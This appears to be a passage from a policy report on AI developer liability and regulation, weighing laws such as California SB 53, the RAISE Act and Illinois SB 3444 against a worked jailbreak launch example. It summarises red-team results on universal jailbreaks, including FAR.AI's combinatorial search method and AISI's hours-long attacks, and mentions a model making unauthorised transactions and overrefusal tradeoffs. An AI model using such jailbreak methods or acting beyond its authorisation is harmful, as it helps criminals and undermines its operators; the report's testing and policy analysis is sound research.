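Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it applied only to the largest and most expensive models, when smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that its rules did not depend on whether people were using a model in a high-risk setting.

A year later he signed a successor, SB 53, which does not bar release. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, follow it, report on new models and notify the state of serious incidents. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. If the company in the launch example had promised in its framework to fix every universal jailbreak before launch, it would break the law by launching without the fix. But it would save $8 million and risk a $1 million fine. It could also change its framework,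 as long as it published the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

New York followed a similar path. In mid-2025 its legislature passed the RAISE Act, which prohibited large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Fitzgerald's *California, New York could become first states to enact laws* described that year's New York and California bills as aimed at harm involving dozens of casualties or billion-dollar damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the New York bill in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it closer to SB 53. The amendments removed the prohibition and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

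Even the original RAISE Act might not have stopped the launch in the example. Its definition of critical harm covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and crimes that a model committed with no meaningful human intervention. A criminal who used a jailbroken model to plan and direct an attack on banks would have intervened throughout. An agent that carried out the whole attack after a single instruction would have been a closer case.

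California has since moved towards outside checks. In 2026 Newsom signed SB 813, under which a state agency will designate independent organisations to assess the risks of new frontier models, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. A companion law, AB 1405, sets up a registry of AI auditors.

### Federal proposals

In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed going further than the states. Their bill would make developers submit advanced models to the Energy Department for testing and approval, as Reason (2025) reported. The company in the launch example would have to show officials its test results and wait for a decision.

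In September 2026, Senate negotiators discussed a less demanding version, according to Rozen's *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (2026). Developers would have a duty of care to design their models with the goal of preventing "catastrophic risks", and the government could block certain models it considered unsafe. A company could challenge a decision to block its model in federal court. The proposal would also block some state laws on the same risks.

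Under the bill, the commerce secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps and send government auditors to test its products, according to Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). The negotiators had not settled what "reasonable" would mean or exactly how much power the government would have. They also seemed to differ on which catastrophes to cover. Senator Ted Cruz spoke of biological and nuclear threats, while Senator Maria Cantwell also wanted tests for sophisticated cyberattacks. If the bill covered only the threats Cruz described, it might not apply to the jailbreak in the launch example.

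President Trump suggested in mid-September that he would not sign new rules, saying the government already had adequate tools. By the end of the month the talks had stalled, and it was unclear whether the senators could even introduce a bill before the November election, according to Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026).

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compared its requirements for frontier models with those of the states. In July Obernolte followed it with the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which relies mainly on reporting and independent verification. The commerce secretary could also suspend or restrict a developer's activities to address an imminent catastrophic risk,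 according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). Developers that broke the law could face penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day.

The daily penalty is a big difference from California's law. If leaving the jailbreak in place violated one of the Act's duties, the maximum fine would exceed the cost of the fix on the ninth day. But the emergency power might not stop the launch itself, because officials would have trouble describing a 3% chance of a future attack as imminent. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, similarly criticizes it for letting the government learn a great deal but act only on large events, since three of the four kinds of incident developers must report require no actual harm.

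Another House bill from July, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers to remain able to slow down or shut off their most advanced systems. The Homeland Security Department could order emergency action against a system that might cause catastrophic harm, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). Like the FRONTIER Act's emergency power, this power would be more useful for stopping a model that had become dangerous than for deciding whether to release one.

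If the company in the launch example tried to release its model without the fix, these laws and proposals would probably work as follows:

| Law or proposal | Effect on the launch |
|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Forbidden in the EU, if the Act covers both the model and the jailbreak |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | Forbidden, if the likely target was critical infrastructure and a court considered a 3% risk unreasonable |
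| California SB 53 | Allowed, with a fine of up to $1 million if the launch broke the company's own framework |
| New York RAISE Act, as first passed | Probably allowed if a human criminal would direct the attack |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Allowed, with fines for breaking the disclosure and safety-framework rules |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | On hold until the Energy Department approved the model |
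| Senate draft of September 2026 | Officials could block it, if the bill covered financial cyberattacks |
| FRONTIER Act | Probably allowed until the danger became imminent |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Allowed unless officials judged that the model could cause a catastrophe |

### Choosing a threshold

A rule that blocked a model for any known jailbreak would catch trivial flaws like the one in the Amazon report. A rule that required an imminent catastrophe would seldom stop anything before release. A workable threshold has to lie somewhere between them, and the launch example shows how much depends on exactly where. Suppose a regulator set a maximum acceptable chance of a $1 billion disaster:

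| Maximum chance | Without the fix (3%) | With the fix (1%) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Allowed | Allowed |
| 2% | Blocked | Allowed |
| 0.5% | Blocked | Blocked |

Only the middle rule makes the company fix the jailbreak and then lets it launch. No regulator could measure the odds this accurately, so a real rule would have to rely on what testers can observe.

A rule could block a release only for a named flaw that testers can reproduce and that gives an attacker a serious new ability. On Anthropic's evidence, this rule would have allowed Fable's release, because weaker models could do the same things. The jailbreak in the launch example would block a release if no other available tool could produce a similar attack. Anthropic's proposed severity scale includes this comparison with existing tools.

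Suppose a regulator judges a new model by how much risk it adds to what is already available. Once one company releases a model with a dangerous flaw, its competitors can argue that the same flaw in their own models adds nothing new. Each release makes the next one easier to excuse, and companies have little reason to fix the flaw first. The regulator could avoid this by comparing new models only with tools that were considered acceptably safe, or by ordering all the companies to fix the flaw by the same date.

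The rule must also specify what happens if testers are slow. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined a framework that would require CAISI to evaluate models before release. CAISI could not block them, and developers could launch anyway if it missed its deadline. The institute concluded that the requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up. Making companies wait indefinitely would solve that problem but let an understaffed agency hold up every launch. The institute thought government assessments could be faster and more independent than those from a new industry of private assessors, because there are only about five leading developers.

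Alignment failures need a different threshold, because developers often measure them as rates. A strict ban on releasing models with known flaws would have blocked GPT-6 Astra over its unauthorised transactions and left customers with the older GPT-5.6 Sol, which made them more often in OpenAI's tests. The regulator would do better to set a maximum rate for both models, or at least to consider which model people will use if it blocks the new one.

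## The case for limiting developers' liability

People who want to limit developers' liability worry mainly that heavy liability would prevent useful things. Few of them think AI companies should never pay for harm. They usually want the law to place responsibility on whoever chose a risky use for the model, or to protect developers that follow agreed safety rules.

### Uses that no maker can foresee

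Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded the Google Brain research team, criticised California's SB 1047 in *Time* magazine by comparing a general-purpose model to an electric motor, which can power a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. The Argument's *We need to be able to sue AI companies* quotes his view that "it makes more sense to regulate a blender, rather than its motor." Ng argued that no motor maker can guarantee its product will never be used in a bomb, so holding it liable for such uses would put it "in an impossible situation". Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, argued similarly in *Fortune* in 2024 that developers can't predict every use of their models.

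The Argument replies that a chatbot is the result of thousands of product decisions, and that nearly all users get it directly from the company that controls it. This is a good answer for chatbots, but a weaker one for a model that thousands of other businesses build into their own products.

Negligence law also doesn't require developers to guarantee that nobody will misuse a model, which is the duty Ng argues against. The motor in his analogy works as its maker intended, whereas a jailbreak defeats safeguards that the developer thought the model needed. If the developer knows about the flaw, it has already foreseen the misuse.

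Still, the history of medical implants suggests that Ng's worry is realistic. In the 1980s a small company, Vitek, made jaw implants with DuPont's Teflon, and the implants broke down inside patients. Vitek went bankrupt, so patients sued DuPont. DuPont won almost every case, but its legal costs far exceeded what it had earned from the material, and it stopped supplying makers of permanent implants. Other suppliers withdrew too.

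In a 2022 paper in the *American Economic Journal: Economic Policy*, Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices before and after the lawsuits began. Implant patents fell by about a third relative to the others, while patents for the polymers showed no significant change. The decline was among the companies that needed the material. AI developers might likewise stop serving health-care start-ups if the legal risk from each one far exceeded the fees it paid.

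Congress responded in 1998 with a law that protects suppliers of implant materials from most such claims. A supplier loses the protection if its material doesn't meet the buyer's specifications. Congress could pass a similar law for AI that protects a developer whose model works as described, but not one that hides a known flaw from its customers.

### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

Economists who study law often say that liability should fall on whoever can avoid an accident at the lowest cost. In AI, that may be the business using the model. A hospital knows which of a model's mistakes would endanger patients and can have a nurse check its answers, while the developer may not know that the hospital is using it. One of Meta's objections to SB 1047 was that there are "many different actors involved" in building AI systems, so the original developer shouldn't necessarily be responsible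 for what a model does.

The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in 2025, follows this reasoning. It would protect developers from many lawsuits when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their models, if the developers publicly document how the models work and where they fail.

There is some evidence that users take more care when they can't sue the manufacturer. In 1994 Congress ended manufacturers' liability for most accidents in small aircraft at least 18 years old. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok found in a 2012 paper that the end of this liability was associated with a fall of about 13.6% in the probability of an accident. Owners retired old planes, made fewer night flights and filed more flight plans.

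But those pilots were protecting their own lives. In the launch example, the user is a criminal who wants the attack to succeed, and the victims are strangers. Banks could strengthen their own defences, but if 500 of them each had to spend $50,000 for the same protection, the total would be $25 million, compared with $8 million for the fix. The banks would also have to know about the jailbreak, and only the company does.

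Meta's objection is more convincing when a customer changes the model. The Argument accepts that the original developer may not be to blame if someone retrains a model extensively to misuse it.

### Small companies and foreign rivals

Li warned that SB 1047 would most harm universities, public research and small companies, which were already at a disadvantage to the technology giants. An $8 million fix is a minor expense for a large company but could put a start-up out of business. Large companies can also afford specialist lawyers and better insurance.

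Legislators in several states have exempted small developers. The frontier AI laws of New York and Illinois reserve their main duties for companies with over $500 million in revenue and models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, according to Wilson Sonsini, a law firm. But small companies can also release dangerous models, and ordinary negligence law does not exempt them. Bankruptcy already roughly caps small companies' liability, which weakens their reason to fix known flaws.

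Foreign competition is a harder problem. A Chinese developer with no American assets could ignore an American court's judgment, and customers might choose its model if liability made American ones more expensive. OpenAI and the sponsors of this year's House draft say national rules should help keep the United States ahead in AI.

The advantage foreign developers would gain depends on the liability rule. Suppose an American company applies the fix in the launch example and a foreign rival whose model has the same flaw does not. The rival saves $8 million under negligence. Under strict liability it saves $18 million, because it also avoids the $10 million in expected damages that the American company still has to pay.

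Courts could reach American businesses that host a foreign model or build products on it. If a criminal downloaded the weights directly, though, there might be nobody worth suing. Shielding American developers from liability would not help that criminal's victims, but it would keep American companies from losing customers to foreign developers that never pay damages.

### Weights that nobody can recall

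A developer that publishes a model's weights can't patch downloaded copies and usually can't see how people use them. Open-ended liability would therefore expose it to claims over harm it can no longer prevent. The Future of Life Institute's bill, which includes five years of liability for open models, shows that this concern is real. If developers responded by keeping their weights private, universities and small companies would lose models that they can study, modify and run on their own computers.

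This is a good argument against duties to recall or repair an open model, but a poor one against fixing known flaws before release, because being unable to patch a model later is a reason to take more care at the start. Suppose the extra danger from the jailbreak in the launch example is spread evenly over a year. A company that hosts its model and applies the fix three months after launch causes $5 million of extra expected harm. A company that publishes the weights without the fix causes the full $20 million, because it can't apply the fix to copies that other people hold.

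But people can retrain an open model to remove its refusals, so the fix may not last, and a criminal may not need the jailbreak. The fix might then prevent too little harm to justify its cost, in which case negligence law wouldn't require it. The developer could instead try leaving dangerous material out of the training data, or decide not to publish the weights. A rule about fixable flaws would therefore require little of many open developers, unless courts treated publication itself as careless.

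### Medical advice and other useful answers

Public opinion favours strict standards for advice. In a poll by The Argument, 79% of respondents said companies definitely or probably should be liable if following a chatbot's advice led to harm. The poll also found that 75% would hold chatbots' medical advice to the same standards as licensed advisers.

The magazine supports lawsuits against AI companies but disagrees with its respondents on this point. Like Ramakrishnan, it worries that models would refuse to answer medical questions, and that some people would miss a timely warning to go to the emergency room. Most of the harm would fall on people who can't easily see a doctor.

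This objection works mainly against strict liability. A known flaw is often much narrower than the function it affects. Suppose testers discover that a model confuses milligrams with millilitres when parents ask about a children's medicine. The developer can correct the error, or block that kind of question until it does, without making the model refuse to discuss health. The developer would have a stronger defence under the Hand formula if the only fix were to refuse all medical questions.

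Juries may not weigh those benefits properly, because they will see the child who received the wrong dose but not the thousands of people who received good advice. A developer that fears jurors' sympathy for the child may make its model refuse more questions than the law requires.

### Liability and innovation in other industries

In research on older industries, more liability hasn't always meant less innovation. In a 1993 paper in the *Journal of Political Economy*, Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore compared American manufacturers' product liability costs with their research spending and new products. At low to moderate levels of liability costs, higher costs went with more product innovation. At the sample average, liability raised research spending relative to sales by 15%. At very high levels, the effect was negative.

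In a 2017 paper, Galasso and Luo also found that when states limited the liability of doctors and other health-care providers, patents for medical devices fell, mainly among inventors in those states. A likely reason is that doctors who worry less about lawsuits are less willing to pay for safer equipment.

The implant study shows the opposite effect, but the suppliers there faced claims far out of proportion to their sales. The amount of liability, and who bears it, seems to matter more than whether it exists. A developer that has to pay for harm caused by a skipped fix is more like Viscusi and Moore's typical manufacturers than DuPont, while the implant study is a better guide for a developer facing unlimited claims over a free model. None of these industries had products that could cause a trillion-dollar disaster, so they provide little evidence about rules for catastrophes.

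### Illinois SB 3444

The best-known attempt to shield AI developers from liability was Illinois bill SB 3444, which Senator Bill Cunningham introduced in February 2026 and OpenAI supported. A company spokesperson told Wired that such approaches focused on "reducing the risk of serious harm from the most advanced AI systems" while still letting people and businesses use those systems (Tolomia, 2026, *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*).

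Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, as the bill is formally called, a frontier developer would not be liable for a "critical harm" that it did not cause "intentionally or recklessly". To qualify, it had to:

- publish a safety plan and follow it before releasing the model
- publish a report at release, summarising its test results and what it had done about the risks

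The developer could leave out details to protect security or trade secrets. It could skip both documents if it reasonably expected the new model not to differ in important ways from one it had already evaluated. A developer with a similar safety plan could also qualify by agreeing to follow the European Union's code for general-purpose AI, or by giving a federal agency access to its models for testing.

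A critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm also had to involve either a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model acting with "no meaningful human intervention" in a way that would be a crime if a human did it. Some news reports wrongly suggested that the shield covered any disaster of that size.

These definitions produce strange results. A developer would be liable as usual if its model helped someone kill 99 people with a chemical weapon, but might be shielded if the attack killed 100. In the launch example, the shield would not apply if a criminal directed the attack on the banks throughout, but might if an AI agent carried out the attack by itself and the losses counted as property damage.

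The victims would then have to prove recklessness, and their best evidence would be the company's own test report. The company knew about the jailbreak and that it could lead to a $1 billion disaster, but declined to spend $8 million. It might argue that a 3% risk was too small for its decision to be reckless, or that releasing the model was not the same as causing the attack. As under negligence, spending the $8 million would break even if victims won a little over a quarter of the time, but recklessness is much harder to prove than carelessness.

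Anat Lior, who proposed a duty to warn about dangerous users, said the bill was "setting the bar very low". Weil called its approach "pretty indefensible" because it would give developers near-total protection in return for a very weak requirement. Munis (2026) reported both criticisms in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*, along with Anthropic's opposition to the bill. Cesar Fernandez, who handles Anthropic's relations with state governments, said transparency laws should not provide a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability".

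In May OpenAI backed away from the liability shield. "We do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444," OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate in written testimony. Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* published part of it. Niedermeyer said the company had backed the bill as a step towards consistent national rules, and that some people had mistaken its silence on the shield for an endorsement. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the sponsor's description of the bill as "an initiative of OpenAI", or with the shield being the bill's central provision.

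SB 3444 never left committee. The Senate sent it back to its Assignments Committee on 22 May, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), and it will lapse in January 2027 unless legislators revive it first. Zimmermann reported in *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed a different bill, SB 315. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July. It requires large developers to have outside audits, a first among the states, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026). Only the attorney general can enforce the new law, but that restriction does not shield developers from claims under ordinary tort law.

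### Certificates and presumptions

Certification by an independent organisation could give developers some protection while requiring more of them than a published plan. The organisation's experts would inspect the model and the company's practices. If someone later sued a certified developer, the court would presume that the developer had taken reasonable care, and the victim would need evidence to rebut that presumption. Colorado's 2024 AI Act used a similar presumption in state enforcement cases about algorithmic discrimination, though the state replaced that law in May 2026.

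An early version of California's SB 813 went further and would have made certification an affirmative defence to claims for personal injury and property damage. A certified developer could have won even if the victim proved it had been careless.

For a known flaw, the result would depend on whether the certifier also knew about it. If the company in the launch example found the jailbreak after being certified and kept quiet, the test report should easily overcome a presumption but might not defeat a full defence. If the certifier knew about the jailbreak and approved the model anyway, victims would have a harder case under either version. The law could deal with concealment by making a certificate invalid for any serious flaw the developer hid.

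Developers would choose and pay their certifiers, so a lenient certifier might attract more business. The June 2026 House draft (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) tries to prevent this by requiring auditors to have a federal licence, which they can lose. But the draft would also make licensed auditors almost immune from lawsuits over catastrophes. Victims could sue only for death or serious physical injury, and would need clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct. A bank that lost $50 million would have no claim against an auditor that had carelessly approved the model's safeguards. The draft doesn't give developers the same immunity.

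### Fifty states and the federal override

OpenAI warned against a "patchwork of inconsistent state requirements" in its testimony for SB 3444. The concern is reasonable because a developer that offers one hosted model across the country can't easily run a different version in each state, so the strictest state's rules may in effect determine what people in other states can use.

So far, though, the states have mostly copied one another. California, New York and Illinois based their frontier AI laws on a template that "has effectively become a national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Developers still face different agencies and different rules on audits and whistleblowers. Tort law varies more, because each state's courts decide questions such as whether software is a product. Carmakers have sold the same models under fifty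 systems of tort law for decades, at some cost.

The House draft, the Great American AI Act, would bar states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. Representative Jay Obernolte said he wanted "a clear federal framework that promotes innovation" and protects Americans. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a document from Lori Trahan's office listed the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois among those the federal government would take over.

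The override would not block ordinary tort suits. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* states that the override does not affect common-law remedies, laws of general applicability, or laws on the use or deployment of AI. Victims in the launch example could still sue for negligence or under a state's general product liability law. They might no longer be able to use a breach of an overridden state safety law as evidence, but a breach of the new federal duties could serve the same purpose.

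New AI-specific state laws are less certain to survive. A court would have to decide whether Rhode Island's strict liability bill regulates development or only adds a cost to deployment. A state ban on releasing models with known flaws seems to regulate deployment, but the developer might have to retrain its model to comply. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* identifies the line between development and deployment as one of the draft's main open questions.

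Opponents doubt the exchange is worthwhile. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the draft would turn the current minimum for state laws into "a federal ceiling". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". Industry and labour groups also opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

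Congress has not enacted the draft, which its sponsors released for comment, or the FRONTIER Act. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported that the Act took its audit and transparency rules from the draft.

### A rule limited to known flaws that the developer could fix

A narrower rule would make developers pay only for harm from known flaws that they could reasonably have fixed before release. Ng's motor maker would owe nothing for harm from uses it hadn't foreseen, and a medical chatbot could make occasional mistakes without bankrupting its developer.

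Legal costs are harder to avoid, as DuPont discovered. Even a developer with a good defence would have to argue about what it knew and whether a fix was available. In the launch example, these costs hardly matter. If the company applied the fix and defending itself after a disaster cost $20 million, its legal bill would average $200,000 per launch. Thousands of small claims over a cheap or free model would be a much bigger burden.

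Courts could dismiss weak claims early if victims had to identify the flaw and the missing fix at the start of a case. But victims usually need the company's internal documents to do that. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) propose an independent clearinghouse that would accept reports of jailbreaks, grade their severity and notify every affected developer. Its dated records could show when a developer learned of a jailbreak and how quickly its competitors fixed the same one. They could also help a developer prove that nobody had told it about the jailbreak.

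Legislators could combine this rule with a liability shield. SB 3444 offered protection in return for a plan and a report, neither of which had to include a commitment to fix anything. If the bill had also required developers to fix serious known jailbreaks wherever a reasonable fix existed, the company in the launch example would have lost its protection by skipping the fix. People harmed because of the remaining 1% risk would still have received nothing, and a foreign developer could still have ignored the arrangement.

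## Can known flaws be fixed before release, and at what cost?

A rule about fixable flaws is worth having only if developers can fix a good share of the flaws they find. In arguments about jailbreaks, people often confuse three claims:

- No model can resist every jailbreak.
- A developer can usually block a particular jailbreak once it knows about it.
- A developer can make a whole known class of jailbreaks expensive to use.

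All three are probably true. Critics can be right that a developer should have blocked the jailbreak in its test report even if, as the developer says, its models will always have some.

Because no model can resist every jailbreak, a law that allowed only jailbreak-proof models would block every release. Even careful developers will sometimes release a model that helps a criminal, and the choice between negligence and strict liability determines who bears the resulting loss.

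If developers couldn't block the particular jailbreaks they know about, negligence claims and claims under the American test for design defects would rarely succeed, and a bar on release would keep most models off the market. The cost of blocking a whole class of jailbreaks matters when a criminal uses one the developer never found. A court might then ask whether competitors' ordinary defences would have stopped it.

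### Blocking a particular jailbreak

Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn about it. The companies' own results support this. OpenAI reduced the success rate of its best automated attack on GPT-5.6 to zero, and Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5 stops nearly every use of the technique described in the Amazon report.

Those results cover the attacks that the testers reported, but a real attacker will try variations. Researchers at FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, built a set of jailbreaks by taking most of the ideas from public sources and usually adapting them instead of copying them. They expected developers to have patched the exact prompts in circulation but not always the ideas behind them.

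In the launch example, the $8 million fix lowers the risk from 3% to 1%. A fix that worked only on the testers' exact prompt would probably lower the risk by much less, and might not be worth the money.

A fix also has to work in the version people use. AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request AISI tried, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but AISI couldn't check the final version because of a configuration problem.

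Some jailbreaks may have no quick fix. Anthropic's draft scale for jailbreak severity allows graders to raise a score if the jailbreak exploits a fundamental capability that would take a long time to patch. A company that found such a jailbreak two weeks before launch would have to restrict the model, delay it, or release it despite the risk.

### FAR.AI's tests

The best evidence on whole classes of jailbreaks comes from *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), which reports FAR.AI's tests of four leading models in July 2026. FAR.AI broke known jailbreaks into 67 building blocks, which can combine in over 100 million ways. It tried 1,000 random combinations and 500 that an experienced red-teamer chose, sending the models several hundred thousand prompts in total.

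The prompts asked for help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, explosive, or radiological and nuclear weapons. FAR.AI first tried each combination on eight requests in each of these five areas. Combinations that worked on at least half went on to a second test with 24 new requests. Those that again worked on at least half went on to the full set of 72. FAR.AI called a jailbreak universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the full set in at least one area.

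| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert choices | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

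More than three quarters of the expert's choices were universal jailbreaks for Grok. According to FAR.AI's summary, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), an attacker could expect to find one for cyberattacks alone for $24.

The $14,000 figure is a statistical lower bound, which FAR.AI calculated from a search that found nothing. It applies only to someone who has FAR.AI's toolkit and searches at random. FAR.AI excluded attacks that adapt to the model's responses, which can be much more powerful. In February 2026, AISI announced one such attack that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

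The results are approximate for other reasons too. An automated system judged whether each attack had worked. FAR.AI compared its verdicts with human judgments of 600 attempts and found that it had missed 23.6% of the successful ones. A jailbreak that really worked on 80% of requests might therefore score about 61% and not count as universal. False alarms were much rarer, at 2.3%. FAR.AI also didn't check whether the dangerous answers were accurate, so some of them may have been useless to an attacker.

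These problems are unlikely to explain a difference as large as 385 to zero. The security company F5 got a similar ranking from its own benchmark in August. F5's *Capability is closing the open-closed gap, security is not* (2026) ranked Fable 5 first for security and Grok 4.5 last.

### A minimum standard

FAR.AI used the same set of attacks to define a minimum standard. To meet it, a developer must have reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards, so that nobody can reliably use these known or easily discovered jailbreaks to get help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. The standard requires only defences that are publicly described and that several leading developers already use. Timm and colleagues recommend putting several in place, so that one can catch what another misses:

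- filters on what goes into the model and what comes out
- monitors that read the model's reasoning
- monitors that look for signs of danger in the model's internal activity
- training that stops users from overriding the developer's safety instructions

Passing doesn't show that a model is secure, but failing suggests that its developer left out protection its competitors already have. That would be useful evidence in a negligence case, similar to the evidence about radios in *The T.J. Hooper*. Victims could also point to a competitor's safeguards as the reasonable alternative design that most product-defect claims require.

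The comparison with the radios isn't perfect, because a tug owner could buy and install a radio before the next voyage. The strongest safeguards FAR.AI tested seem to have taken more than a year of work. Anthropic introduced an early version of its classifiers in May 2025, and OpenAI followed with a layered system that July. A company that had built nothing similar couldn't catch up in the last two weeks before a launch. Its mistake would have been starting too late, and a court could still find that it should have delayed the launch.

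Google disputes that fixing jailbreaks is quick. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote its view that doing so "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", but argue that some methods let a developer block an entire class of jailbreaks after seeing only a few examples. Gleave runs FAR.AI, so he has an interest in the success of its standard. Both sides may be partly right, since developers that already have good classifiers can retrain them quickly, but others must build them first.

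Grok's later results suggest that a weak developer can improve. Grok 4.7 High ranked third in a later version of F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, ahead of Claude Opus 5. F5 doesn't use FAR.AI's tests, so the ranking doesn't prove that the newer model would meet the minimum standard.

### What determined testers still find

FAR.AI's failure to find a universal jailbreak in GPT-5.6 Sol didn't mean that none existed. Five days after FAR.AI published its results, Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote that the most recent universal jailbreak of a leading model had got Sol to help with cyberattacks.

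AISI's repeated success against GPT-5.6 is also compatible with FAR.AI's results. AISI's testers had inside information that ordinary criminals lack, including OpenAI's exact policy wording. But they often needed only hours, so a skilled and patient attacker might still succeed without that information.

AISI broke every system it tested for its December 2025 trends report, but the time its expert testers needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours, roughly a 40-fold increase, according to UKTN's *AI safeguards improving but still vulnerable, report finds* (2025). In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI researcher Davies (2025) attributed the improvement to investment in safeguards. Greater capability alone did not make models much harder to jailbreak.

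In September 2026, OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests on a set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI ran these tests without the classifiers that protect the released product. The comparison is a little unfair to Sol because, according to OpenAI's system card, some of its jailbreak tests use prompts designed to defeat earlier models.

Courts would have trouble turning such figures into a required level of safety. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, notes that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards against biological misuse work, or to compare them across models. FAR.AI's standard partly fills this gap. It would help a jury identify a developer that did far too little, but it would not help them decide whether a developer that met the standard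 should have done more.

### What fixes cost

Safeguards often block legitimate requests. Anthropic set Fable 5's classifiers to block some requests that were probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones would get through. It also blocks Fable 5 from work that security professionals do every day, such as testing whether they can break into a client's network, because Anthropic can't yet reliably tell who has permission. When the classifiers block a request, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, responds instead, so the user may still get help.

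Ruby on Rails (2026), the project behind a popular tool for building websites, tested whether coding models could fix security problems listed in a report written like penetration test results. Fable 5 failed all three attempts, while its successor, Fable 5.1, fixed every problem. Three attempts are very few, but the result suggests that some of the cost is temporary.

OpenAI's tests on biology show how the balance can change from one model to the next. These scores are for the models alone, without the monitoring that surrounds them in use:

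| | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests not refused | 69.6% | 91.7% | 98.9% |
| Severe requests handled safely | 96.1% | 95.8% | 94.3% |

Between GPT-5.4 and Sol, OpenAI nearly eliminated the unnecessary refusals in this test, but the model became slightly less safe. A developer could reasonably accept that tradeoff if its other safeguards caught the extra dangerous answers. OpenAI reported that Astra improved on both measures in its general safety tests. Neither a company nor a court estimating the burden of the precaution should assume that the refusals caused by today's fix will be permanent.

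Fixing flaws can also delay training and release, and take staff from other work. OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, and held back certain larger training runs for longer. It also delayed parts of Astra's development and release by several weeks while it strengthened the safeguards. Anthropic doubled the number of people working on Fable 5's cyber safeguards in the month before launch by moving staff from other teams.

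Competition discourages such delays. Independent evaluators used to have about five weeks to test a model before release, but now sometimes have as few as five days, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). If a tester finds a serious flaw on the fourth day, the company has very little time to fix it without postponing the launch.

Users also lose some privacy. OpenAI uses automated systems to look for dangerous patterns across several conversations, and its staff may review accounts that cross a risk threshold. This requires a company to retain enough of people's conversations to connect them. Security researchers who want fewer restrictions may have to prove their identity. The company's added expenses can also be large. OpenAI says monitoring Astra for misbehaviour whenever it uses tools has a "significant compute cost".

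The $8 million in the launch example represents all these kinds of costs. Some, like computing, are easy to put in dollars. Others, such as lost privacy, fall on users and never appear in the company's accounts, but the Hand formula includes them too.

### Open weights and the limits of removing knowledge

Most of these safeguards run on the company's computers, so they don't protect open-weight models. Davies found that open-weight models were about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. A developer that plans to publish its weights can instead try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model.

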